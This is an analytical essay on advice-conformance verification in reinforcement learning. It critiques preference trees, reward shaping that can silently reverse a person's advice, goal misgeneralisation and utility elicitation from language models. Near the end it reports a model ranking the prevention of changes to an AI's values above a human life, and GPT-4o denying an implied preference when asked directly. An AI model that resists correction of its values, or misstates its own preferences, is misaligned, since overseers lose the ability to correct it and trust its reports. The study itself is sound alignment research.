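# Can non-experts detect value mismatches from explanations of an agent's preferences?

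## Why good performance does not show that an agent shares a person's preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number as a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Learning can take very long when rewards are rare or there are many possible actions, so researchers often let a person speed it up with advice. That person doesn't have to be an engineer, and may care about how the agent does its task as much as whether it succeeds. It is usually easy to see whether the agent succeeds but harder to see whether it followed the advice, because it can succeed by following the advice, ignoring it, or even doing the opposite.

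Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. A person who preferred the robot to stand upright gave advice by choosing between pictures of it in different postures, and the training software converted those choices into an extra reward on top of the reward for walking. After training, the robot walked nearly as well as an agent that had received no advice. But when Verma and colleagues inspected the learned reward, it was higher for bent postures than for straight ones. Someone who had asked for an upright robot and saw only that it walked well could easily have concluded that the advice had worked.

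### The walking task and its reward

The humanoid, a standard test problem, is a useful example for defining some terms. Farama Foundation's documentation page *Humanoid* describes a robot with a torso, two arms and two legs. A state is one situation the agent can be in, which here means a posture and its accompanying speeds and forces, recorded as 348 numbers. An action, for this robot, is a choice of turning force at each of 17 joints. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most methods share, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, then observes the next state and a single number, the reward.

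The agent is trained to maximise the environment reward, the score that defines the task. The humanoid robot earns 5 points for each time step in which its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 points per step for every metre per second of forward speed. Large joint forces and hard contacts each subtract a little. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso leaves the permitted height range, which ends it early. A robot that only stays up for a whole episode therefore collects about 5,000 points, and one that also walks at 1.2 metres per second collects about 6,500, before the deductions.

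No part of this score depends directly on posture. The robot's torso starts at a height of 1.4 metres, but a robot that walks in a crouch with its torso at 1.1 metres earns the same 5 points per step as an upright one. (The page documents version 5 of the task, and Verma and colleagues used version 2, but the version history lists no posture term added or removed between them.) A person who wants the robot to keep its back straight therefore has a preference that the score does not measure.

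### How training can discard advice and still succeed

In the humanoid experiment the advice entered through reward shaping, which means adding a second reward to the first. Verma and colleagues took their learning method from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, where the agent trains on a shaped reward of this form:

shaped reward = environment reward + *z* × advice reward

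The advice reward gives each state a number, which is high when the person's choices favour that state. The software multiplies this number by a weight *z*, which it learns during training and which can differ from state to state. Suppose, for illustration, that standing still earns 5 points a step and a bent-kneed walk earns 6.5, and that the advice reward is 2 for standing upright and 0 for the walk. Standing is then worth 7 points if *z* is 1, which is more than the walk, but 6 if *z* is 0.5, which is less. If *z* is −0.5, standing is worth 4, because the advice now lowers the score for the posture the person asked for.

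The outcome therefore depends on how the software sets *z*. Hu and colleagues' method nests two optimisations. The inner one adjusts the policy to maximise shaped reward, and the outer one adjusts *z* to maximise the environment reward that the resulting policy collects. The outer optimisation deliberately has no term for fidelity to the person, because Hu and colleagues wanted protection against advice that people had translated badly into numbers. Their method keeps such advice only where it helps with the task.

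In one of their experiments, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, while a harmful advice reward penalised it whenever the pole came closer to upright. In the version with continuous forces, two of their three algorithms still reached about 180 steps, roughly the level of an agent without advice. The learned weights were negative, so the algorithms had reversed the bad advice and were using it. In another experiment, the advice was to keep joint forces small, and the agents were five simulated robots, including the same humanoid. For two of the others, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, training under this advice even raised the joint forces, and an observer who saw only the scores could not have known that.

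Potential-based shaping, an older form of shaping that Hu and colleagues describe as background, is designed to give an agent advice without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a rough measure of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero, every course of action from the same start gains the same total extra reward, so the advice does not change the best policy. It can speed up learning, but it cannot make an upright walk the best policy if it was not the best already.

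Researchers still study methods that tune the extra reward to serve the task. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats the work of Hu and colleagues as part of a continuing line of research.

Verma and colleagues trained three humanoid agents. The first learned from the environment reward alone, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The second also received "good" advice, with an advice reward equal to the environment reward. The third received "bad" advice, the preference for standing. Verma and colleagues call advice good or bad only according to its fit with the environment reward, and they grant that the standing advice may be valid in the person's own view of the task. Their learning curves plot the reward each agent collected during training, and they describe the badly advised agent as coming "close to optimal".

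The curves are weak evidence for anything more precise than a rough match in performance. The text does not quantify the gap between the agents, and the curve for the agent without advice stops at the 350k mark because it had met the threshold for convergence. After that point, the plot compares only the two advised agents. But a rough match is enough for the argument, because if training that keeps the advice and training that rejects it lead to similar scores, a good score is no evidence of which training an agent received.

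### What people conclude from success

Verma and colleagues assume that the person would credit the advice, but do not test this. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021), a position paper from the same research group, gives a reason to take the worry seriously. People who work with an agent form a model of what it will do and use that model to decide which advice to give next, so a wrong belief about the last piece of advice would carry over into the next.

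Later experiments come closer to testing this, though not directly. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 online participants correct an agent's moves in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, the software proposed a new policy, and most participants watched the old and new policies side by side before choosing between them. The instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update had lowered the agent's average score, participants who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who watched them on a board the researchers' software had picked to highlight the difference. Part of the gap may come from the boards, since an update can look good on one board and be worse on most. Participants were also judging whether the agent had become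 better at a game with known points, not whether it had followed their advice. Still, Solomon and colleagues conclude that people often assumed improvement by default, and the same assumption would mislead the humanoid's adviser.

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reanalysed 816 statements that observers had made about learning agents and found that people "seem to equate visible task success with learning". Most of their examples are the reverse of the humanoid case, with observers seeing a robot fail and declaring that it was learning nothing. In both cases, people infer an agent's hidden workings from its visible results.

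### Two kinds of mismatch

The problem with the humanoid arises because the person and the task's designer asked for different things. An agent can also go wrong when the reward fits the intended task throughout training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, going to the coin and going to that location had looked the same. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that two goals may be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour in new conditions.

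In a value mismatch, what a person wants can therefore differ from what the agent is rewarded for, as with the humanoid, or from what the agent pursues, as with the coin. The remedy Verma and colleagues propose works on the agent's reward, so it applies directly to the first kind of mismatch.

### Advice-conformance verification

Verma and colleagues, in a paper at a 2022 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, named the general problem advice-conformance verification. The agent must give the person assurances or explanations that convey whether it conforms to the advice and how much of the advice it disregarded for the sake of its task. If possible, the person should also be able to inspect which parts it rejected.

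Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) had already studied a related problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They looked for a "driver's test", the smallest possible set of queries that would establish whether an agent's behaviour fits a human's values. The result of such a test can settle the question by itself. Verma and colleagues instead show a person an explanation and let that person decide, so their method depends partly on how well the person judges.

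Detecting a mismatch requires expressing the person's wishes and the agent's reward in a form that allows comparison. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2021 that people and AI systems need a lingua franca, a shared vocabulary of terms that already mean something to people, because exchanging only raw images and recordings of motion puts too heavy a load on people. Verma and colleagues also call their solution a lingua franca, but it uses preferences between two states, which are simpler than a vocabulary. A person expresses a preference by choosing between two pictures. Saying that an agent "prefers" one state to another is shorthand for its shaped reward being higher for the first.

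Other researchers define an agent's preferences by its behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put trained agents into mazes that contained two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and counted which object the agent reached first. One score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences defined this way can reveal a value mismatch in an agent like the one with the coin, because they come from what the agent does.

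Verma and colleagues arrange preferences between states in a preference tree, a diagram of a knockout tournament of pairwise choices with the overall winner at the top. The person's choices produce the human tree, and the shaped reward produces the agent tree from the same starting pairs. The person then compares the two trees.

### Six claims behind a "yes"

If non-experts can detect value mismatches in this way, then all of the following must be true.

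1. A person's choices between states capture what the person wants. Choosing upright pictures over bent ones has to reflect a wish for an upright robot, and a limited number of still postures has to be enough to express it.

2. The agent's preferences can take the same form. The shaped reward has to yield a winner for each pair of states in the tournament, and the resulting tree has to represent what training rewards.

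3. Differences between the two trees track differences in values. When the shaped reward departs from the person's wishes, the trees have to differ. When it respects them, the trees have to match, or to differ only in ways that a reader can safely disregard.

4. People notice the differences. Noticing means seeing that two sets of preferences differ. A person who reports a mismatch where there is one scores a hit, and a person who reports one where there is none raises a false alarm. The claim calls for many hits and few false alarms, since somebody who declared every pair of trees different would never miss a mismatch and would be of no use.

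5. People can characterise the differences, which means saying how the preferences differ. For the humanoid, the reader has to get from "these trees are not the same" to "this agent's reward favours bent postures". The trees consist of pictures, so the reader has to work out what the favoured ones have in common.

6. All this holds for non-experts, people without training in AI, programming or formal logic. Verma and colleagues tried their two trees on 20 participants, and what those answers can establish about non-experts depends on who the participants were and on what the researchers asked them.

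## Building a preference tree from a person's choices

Verma and colleagues build the human tree by condensing the person's knockout tournament so that each state appears once. They then turn the tree into the advice reward that the agent trains on. For example, a person might rank four postures, from most to least preferred, as *a* (fully upright), *b* (leaning slightly), *c* (crouching) and *d* (bent double).

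### Picking the states and the pairs

The software first has to pick which states to show people. Verma and colleagues write that the best way to do so may depend on the task, and that earlier work typically sampled uniformly, which gives every state the same chance of being picked. The sample limits what a person can express. If every picture showed a bent robot, the person could not show that they prefer an upright one. Verma and colleagues plan to group similar states so that people see a more varied set.

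The software stores each choice between two pictures as a 0 or a 1, so the person cannot answer that both postures are equally good or that one is far better. Each picture also shows only the robot's posture, not the speeds and forces that are part of its state, so a robot in mid-stride can look the same as one about to topple.

For the tournament, Verma and colleagues use what they call the Braverman–Mossel model, with each state as a player and its environment reward as that player's ability. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, studied how to recover a hidden order from unreliable comparisons, such as the true strength of football teams from league results. In their model, every pair meets once, and the better player wins with some fixed probability above one half. Stanton and Vassilevska Williams (2011), in *Manipulating Single-Elimination Tournaments in the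 Braverman-Mossel Model*, applied this to knockouts and wrote *p* for the probability that the weaker player wins. The model therefore generates match results but does not determine who plays whom. This makes Verma and colleagues' description hard to follow, because in the preference tree the person already supplies the results, and only the first-round pairs, called the draw, are missing.

Verma and colleagues set *p* high to get a random tournament. As *p* approaches one half, the environment reward stops affecting the simulated matches and each becomes a coin toss, so their first-round pairs are probably random or nearly so.

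They choose a high *p* to prevent rigging, but the source they cite supports the opposite conclusion. Stanton and Vassilevska Williams imagined an organiser who knows how every possible match would end and picks the draw so that a chosen player wins. In *Manipulating Stochastically Generated Single-Elimination Tournaments for Nearly All Players* (2011), a later version of the work that renames the model after Condorcet, they prove that in large tournaments a small chance of upsets lets the organiser make almost any player in the top half win. A larger chance extends this to more players, and eventually to all of them. A high *p* therefore doesn't protect against such an organiser, but a random draw does, because nobody chooses the pairs. If the person's answers follow one consistent ranking, their favourite option wins every match it plays, so it reaches the top of the tree under any draw.

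### From bracket to tree

Suppose the draw pairs *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. The person picks *a* and *c*, then picks *a* over *c*, answering three questions in total. The resulting bracket has seven entries (four in the bottom row, two above them and one at the top), with *a* appearing three times and *c* twice.

The software then removes the repeats by working through the bracket recursively. It keeps each state only at the highest point it reached and puts the states it beat immediately below it. In the example, *a* ends up at the top with *b* and *c* below it, and *d* is below *c*.

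Each line in the tree also has a weight, equal to the height of the upper state minus the height of the lower one. Verma and colleagues measure these heights in the original bracket, where the bottom row has height 0. Posture *a* reached height 2, *c* reached height 1, and *b* and *d* stayed at 0. The line from *a* to *b* has weight 2, and the lines from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *d* each have weight 1.

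### From tree to reward

To train an agent with the tree, the software needs numbers. It starts with the states at the ends of the branches, the leaves, and works upwards:

score of a leaf = −*r*<sub>b</sub>

score of any other state = average, over the states directly below it, of (score of the lower state + *r*<sub>e</sub> × weight of the line)

*r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>e</sub> are positive constants. With both set to 1, the leaves *b* and *d* score −1. Posture *c* has only *d* below it and scores −1 + 1 = 0. Posture *a* scores 1, the average of −1 + 2 = 1 for *b* and 0 + 1 = 1 for *c*.

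The printed formula doesn't show whether the bonus for the line belongs inside the average, but it makes little sense with the bonus outside, because the weight refers to one particular lower state. If the bonus is inside, it exactly offsets the difference in height along each line, so every state's score is *r*<sub>e</sub> × height − *r*<sub>b</sub>. Despite the averaging, the score then depends only on how far up the bracket a state got.

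Nearly all the states that the robot passes through in training will be missing from the tree, and the software has to estimate a reward for them by comparison with the states that are in it. The second formula reads:

advice reward of *s* = minimum, over states *s′* in the tree, of (similarity of *s* and *s′*) × (score of *s′*) × (depth of *s′*)

Depth is how far down *s′* sits in the human tree. Verma and colleagues suggest measuring similarity with a metric such as cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them and is highest when they point the same way.

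The minimum in this formula is puzzling. It would suit a measure of distance, because the smallest distance picks out the nearest state in the tree. But the formula minimizes a product that contains a similarity, so as long as the similarities are positive, it tends to pick out a posture with a low score, whether or not that posture looks much like *s*.

Multiplying by depth causes problems even assuming that only the nearest tree state counts. If the top state has depth 0, the winner's score becomes zero. If depth starts at 1, the formula works for four postures but fails in larger tournaments. With sixteen states and both constants at 1, the winner's score of 3 times its depth of 1 gives 3, while the losing finalist's score of 2 times its depth of 2 gives 4. The agent would then get more advice reward for the losing finalist, which may not even be the person's second choice, than for the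 favourite.

None of this affected the agent with good advice, because its advice reward was the environment reward. The preference for standing needed a separate advice reward. If the software followed the formula as printed, that reward may not have matched the person's choices even before training began.

The remaining disagreements between the formulas and the prose look like slips. The prose calls *r*<sub>b</sub> the reward to leaves, but the formula makes it a penalty. The prose also uses the label 0 for a preference for the first of two states, but the formula for the agent's choices uses 1. That formula also compares scores from the tree, while the surrounding text refers to the shaped reward.

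### The same preferences can give different trees

Four states allow three different draws. The person's ranking stays the same in all of them, and so do the constants:

| First round | Final | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* | *a* beats *c* | *a* = 1, *c* = 0, *b* = −1, *d* = −1 |
| *a*–*c* and *b*–*d* | *a* beats *b* | *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1, *d* = −1 |
| *a*–*d* and *b*–*c* | *a* beats *b* | *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1, *d* = −1 |

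Under the first draw, the crouch comes second even though the person prefers the slight lean, because the lean lost to the upright posture in the first round. Under the other two draws, the lean correctly comes second. Those two draws give the same scores but different trees, since *d* is below *b* in one and below *a* in the other.

The first tree is accurate if each line means only that the person chose the upper state over the lower one. The person did choose *a* over *b*, *a* over *c*, and *c* over *d*. The mistake comes from taking a state's height in the tree as a measure of how much the person likes it. The scores are based on height in this way, and a reader who glances at the picture could easily make the same mistake.

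With eight states, one ranking can produce 315 different trees, one for each possible draw. If the human and agent trees came from different draws, they could look different even if the preferences behind them were identical. Verma and colleagues therefore build the agent tree from the same starting pairs as the human tree.

Organisers of sports tournaments have long had the same trouble with second place. The mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote *The True Method of Assigning Prizes* (1883) after watching a lawn tennis tournament where a player who had lost early complained that someone worse than himself had won second prize. Dodgson considered a tournament of 32 players in which the better player always wins each match. The best player always wins first prize, but the second best wins second prize only if the draw puts the two in opposite halves, which has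 a 16 in 31 chance. Otherwise, second prize goes to someone ranked between third and seventeenth. The odds against the best four players all getting their proper prizes are about 12 to 1.

Dodgson proposed letting losers keep playing. His organisers list each player's known superiors, which are those who have beaten the player or beaten someone who did, and eliminate a player only when the list reaches three. A simpler version would correct second place in a preference tree. The person's second choice can only have lost to the favourite, so it must be one of the states directly below the top. In the first draw above, asking whether the person prefers *b* or *c* is enough to identify it. With eight states, there are three candidates, so it takes two more questions.

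### What the tree leaves out

A knockout tournament requires few choices from the person. It takes one choice fewer than the number of states, so four states need 3 of the 6 possible comparisons and eight states need 7 of the 28. But many rankings can fit the same choices. The first tree in the example fits three of the 24 possible orderings: *a b c d*, *a c b d* and *a c d b*. Someone who preferred the crouch to the slight lean would therefore have produced the same tree as the person in the example.

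Eight states can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Each answer rules out half of the orderings that were still possible, so after seven answers the tree fits one in 128 of them, or 315. Guaranteeing a complete ranking takes at least sixteen yes-or-no questions, because fifteen answers can distinguish at most 32,768 orderings.

Missing comparisons also mean that nothing corrects a careless answer, because a state in a knockout goes out after one loss. If a person picks the less preferred picture one time in ten, independently each time, the true favourite wins a tournament of four states 81% of the time and one of eight states 73% of the time. Braverman and Mossel studied the case where every pair is compared, so many right results can outweigh a wrong one. They proved that, with high probability, the most likely order given all the results puts items within a constant distance of their true places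 on average, and misplaces even the worst-placed item by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

A different problem arises if the person has no consistent ranking. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that, under certain conditions, people predictably choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Such options typically differ in several respects at once, as a robot's postures do.

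Suppose a person chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair, and chooses all three over *d*. The winner is then *c* under the first draw in the table, *b* under the second and *a* under the third, so the draw decides even the top of the tree. None of the three trees shows the cycle, because a knockout eliminates a state after one loss, before the comparison that would complete the cycle.

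### An older meaning of the term

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath had introduced the term "preference tree" much earlier, in 1979, for a model of how people choose among many options. Kohli and Jedidi (2017) describe the model in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*. In this kind of tree, each point is a feature, called an aspect, and each option is a whole path from the root to the end of a branch. In Kohli and Jedidi's example, a traveller's tree first divides into ground and air. Ground then divides into train, bus and car, and air into first, business and economy class. The traveller chooses one aspect at a time and drops every option that lacks it.

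The model predicts how likely each choice is by giving every aspect a positive weight. A branch's weight is the sum of the weights of its own aspect and all the aspects below it, and the chance of taking a branch at each split is its share of the total weight there. If all eight aspects in the travel example have weight 1, the ground and air branches each have a weight of 4, so the chance of going by ground is one half and the chance of taking the train is one sixth. If the weight of "air" rises to 5, the air branch has 8 of the total 12, and the chance of taking the train falls to one ninth.

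In the trees of Verma and colleagues, by contrast, every point is a complete option, and its position records which state knocked it out. A Tversky–Sattath tree for the humanoid might begin by dividing upright postures from bent ones, and the reader would see at once which feature mattered. A reader of the tournament version has to discover that feature by comparing pictures. (Reward trees are closer to the older kind, since they test features by name.)

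### Whether the choices capture what the person wants

So far we have treated the person's ranking as fixed and considered only how much of it the tree captures. The first of the six claims also requires that the person's choices reflect what they want from the robot. Researchers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains systems on people's choices between examples of behaviour, have recently tested how much such choices depend on how the question is asked.

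Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's choices without changing the goal behind them. Participants compared short clips of behaviour in tasks with known points, where there is more than one sensible way to judge a clip. In one of their illustrations, a vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A clip in which the vehicle makes three moves towards the destination would score −3, and a clip in which it makes three moves away and picks up a coin would score −2, so the second is better by total points. But the second vehicle would then have six more moves to make than the first, so anyone who judges the quality of the vehicle's decisions should prefer the first clip.

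The researchers could bring participants' choices close to either standard by showing the relevant totals beside the clips or by training them to apply that standard. Changing only the wording of the question was less reliable and had significant effects only for some standards in some settings. Training carried over less well to a new task, where participants' choices did not follow one of the standards, possibly because the exercise had tired them.

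Choices between still pictures of a robot can be read in the same two ways. Someone choosing between a robot standing upright and one leaning into a stride may be judging which posture looks better, or which will lead to better walking. The first judgment supports an advice reward for the posture itself. The second is partly a prediction about what happens next, so rewarding the posture would treat it as something the person wants for its own sake, when they chose it as a means to better walking.

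People's choices also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed online participants 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair saved time by leaving less room for error, and the other drove more cautiously. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The group that saw the crashes favoured the cautious videos more than the group that saw the good driving (*p* = 0.015, where *p* is now the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance).

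The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no introductory video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and counted only the answers in which they expressed extremely high confidence. The result is good evidence that beliefs about an agent can influence people's choices, but weaker evidence that they have much influence in ordinary use.

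The reasoning behind the experiment applies fairly directly to the humanoid. A person who expects the robot to fall over may choose the crouch because it looks stable, while still hoping for a robot that walks upright. Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated advisers to measure how much mistaken expectations lower an agent's score. In a small grid world with cliffs, an agent that made no random moves earned 7.92 points on average when the adviser expected no random moves, and 3.47 when an adviser with the same preferences expected half of its moves to be random.

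Advisers may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that such answers are better treated as survey measurements, which depend on how the survey is designed, than as direct observations of a stable preference. The same caution applies to the humanoid's adviser, who knows that the answers will train the robot.

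None of these experiments used postures, and they concentrated on cases where two reasonable considerations conflict. A strong, simple preference, such as upright over bent double, should be less affected by a change of wording than a fine distinction between a slight lean and a crouch. The first claim is therefore plausible for the broad preference in the humanoid study, but doubtful for the exact order of states further down the tree.

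The human tree cannot help distinguish these cases because it contains only one answer per pair, not how firmly the person held it. Repeating a few questions would give some idea. If the person reversed a choice when shown the same two pictures again with different wording, a difference from the agent tree at that point would be poor evidence that the agent had ignored the advice.

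## Extracting a preference tree from the agent

To build the agent tree, Verma and colleagues replay the person's tournament from the same first-round pairs, but use the agent's shaped reward to pick the winner of each match. The shaped reward is *R* + *zF*, where *R* is the environment reward and *F* is the advice reward, so the tree depends heavily on how training changes the weight *z*.

### How training sets the weights

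Hu and colleagues' method nests two optimisations. Adjusting the weights is harder than training the policy, because *z* affects the environment reward only through the policy. To adjust *z* exactly, the software would have to compute how the policy would have turned out under slightly different weights.

Hu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first gives the policy the weight as an extra input, so the software can calculate directly how a different weight would change the agent's actions. The second calculates how the latest policy update would have differed under other weights. The third, the most elaborate, extends that calculation back through earlier updates. In all three, the weight on a piece of advice tends to rise if following it increases environment reward and to fall if following it reduces that reward.

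The weights started at 1 in Hu and colleagues' pole-balancing experiments. When the advice was helpful and the forces were continuous, two of the algorithms raised the average weight to about 1.5 and 1.8. The researchers also tried advice that was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. Their algorithms, which can give each state its own weight, did better than a version with a single weight for all states. Training can therefore keep one part of a person's advice and discard another.

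*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes later methods, including work from 2023 that optimises the reward function itself, not just the weights on it, and an approach that trains a second agent to produce the extra reward. An agent tree needs only a number for each state, so in principle it would also work with these methods, even when there is no *z* to inspect.

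### Letting the reward decide the matches

For each pair, the software calculates the shaped reward of both states and advances the state with the higher reward to the next round. The agent doesn't have to act, and nobody has to answer questions. Verma and colleagues call the method "anytime" because it uses the current weights and can therefore produce a tree at any point in training.

It matters when in training the agent tree is extracted, because the tree shows the reward only at that moment. An early tree could match the person's advice even if later training overrides it. When Hu and colleagues advised their one-legged hopper to keep its joint forces small, two of the algorithms reduced the forces at first and then raised them again.

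Two pictures of the same posture can have different rewards because the pictures leave out the robot's speed. The reward also depends on the action, but Verma and colleagues compare states alone and don't say which action they assume. If two states tie, the formula advances the second one.

The four postures from the last section show how the weight changes the tree. Suppose that *a* (upright) is a picture of the robot standing still, while in *b* (leaning slightly) it moves at 0.4 metres per second, in *c* (crouching) at 1.2, and in *d* (bent double) at 0.8. Ignoring deductions, and with every torso in the permitted range, the environment rewards are 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 6. For the advice reward, take the scores from the draw that paired *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, which were 1 for *a*, −1 for *b*, 0 for *c* and −1 for *d*. With the same weight for every state, the shaped rewards are:

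| *z* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | First-round winners | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 | *a* and *c* | *a* |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5 | *a* and *c* | *c* |
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 | *b* and *c* | *c* |
| −1 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 | *b* and *d* | *d* |

Only a weight of 2 reproduces the human tree. With a weight of 1, the advice makes *a* beat *b*, but the crouching robot's speed outweighs it in the final. With a weight of 0, the advice has no effect. With a weight of −1, training rewards the robot for doing the opposite of what the person asked, and the posture the person liked least wins.

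### The two humanoid cases

In the "good advice" case, the advice reward equals the environment reward, so the shaped reward is *R* + *zR*, or (1 + *z*)*R*. If *z* is constant across states and greater than −1, shaping multiplies every reward by the same positive number and cannot change the winner of any match. Verma and colleagues found that the learned *z* was roughly constant across states, and the two trees were the same.

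The software computed the choices behind this "human" tree from the environment reward rather than collecting them from a person. The case still checks that the method doesn't produce false differences when training has kept the advice. The match could have failed if the weight *z* had varied between states. For example, two states with environment rewards of 6 and 5 would swap places if their weights were 0 and 0.5, since their shaped rewards would be 6 and 7.5. But a constant *z* above −1 always preserves the order of the rewards, so the match is guaranteed and shows little about how well the method works on real advice.

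The "bad advice" case did use a person's choices, collected through a web interface. The human tree favoured straight postures, while the agent tree, extracted once training had converged, favoured bent ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the agent "had to reject the human advice".

The tree does support the conclusion that the advice failed to prevail in the reward, but the reason is less clear. In the table, a bent posture wins when the advice counts but is outweighed, when it has no effect, and when training reverses it. Verma and colleagues report no values of *z* for this case, so any of these could explain their tree. The difference would matter to the person giving the advice. Making the advice stronger might help if it was outweighed, but would be pointless if its weight were zero and could make things worse if the weight were negative.

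A third tree, built from the environment reward alone with the same starting pairs, would help. If it were identical to the agent tree, we would have no sign that the advice had affected any match. The software could also display the weights directly. Hu and colleagues did this for the pole-balancing task, with a colour map of 100 states that varied in the cart's position and the pole's angle. A map like that is harder to draw for a robot whose state has hundreds of numbers.

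If *z* is close to zero, the agent tree shows little more than the designers' reward function. The adviser may still learn from it that the task rewards forward speed and not a straight back. But the designers could have said so before training began, and the preference for bent postures would be theirs rather than one the agent had developed.

### The reward is not the policy

Even a perfect description of the shaped reward would not show what the agent learned to do, because the policy is a separate set of learned numbers. A good policy may pass through states with low rewards to reach better ones later, and it may never visit some of the states in the tree. Training can also fail to find the best policy. In one version of the pole-balancing task, the standard algorithm without advice levelled off at about 170 steps out of 200, although the reward penalised every fall.

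So a reward favouring bent postures makes it more likely that the humanoid walked bent, but does not prove it. Verma and colleagues compare rewards and scores, but do not measure the trained robot's posture as it walked. Their result is evidence that the reward departed from the advice. Watching the robot would be a better way to learn how it walks.

The limitation is more serious when the reward is right but the agent has learned something else. The agent that went to the coin's old location after researchers moved the coin had been rewarded for collecting it, so an agent tree would put states with the coin collected at the top. A person who wanted the coin would produce the same tree, but the agent would still walk past the coin. Only evidence from behaviour, such as Brown and Young's counts, would reveal the mismatch.

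### Asking a language model to choose

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions, which makes a different kind of extraction possible. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of described outcomes and asked which they would prefer, telling them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

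Instead of holding a knockout, Mazeika and colleagues combine many choices into a score for each outcome, called its utility. Each utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*²<sub>x</sub> + *σ*²<sub>y</sub>) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The probability is one half if two outcomes have equal averages, and about 84% if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5. The software fits the averages and variances to the recorded choices, then tests them on choices not used in the fitting.

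The fit improved as models became larger, and for the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also used the scores to work out trades that no model had been asked to make. They fitted a curve for the utility of saving different numbers of lives in each country, then looked for numbers with equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that GPT-4o may deny this preference when asked directly.

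A disagreement like that is the sort of value mismatch a preference tree is meant to reveal. However, the humanoid's agent tree comes from the signal used in training, whereas these utilities come from the finished model's outputs. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating the reward used to train a language model as the model's own values. Their method avoids that problem, but it requires the model's answers to be stable and to have some relation to what it does elsewhere.

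### How stable the answers are

The utilities Mazeika and colleagues measured in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or put unrelated software logs before the questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

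The broad order of outcomes was similar across tasks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The implied rates of exchange were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none under the other three conditions.

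Close comparisons also depend on which option comes first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using sets of violations of similar severity. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 sets. Averaging each model's answers across orders and levels of severity produced what looked like a tidy ranking for four of the five models, but three of those rankings matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

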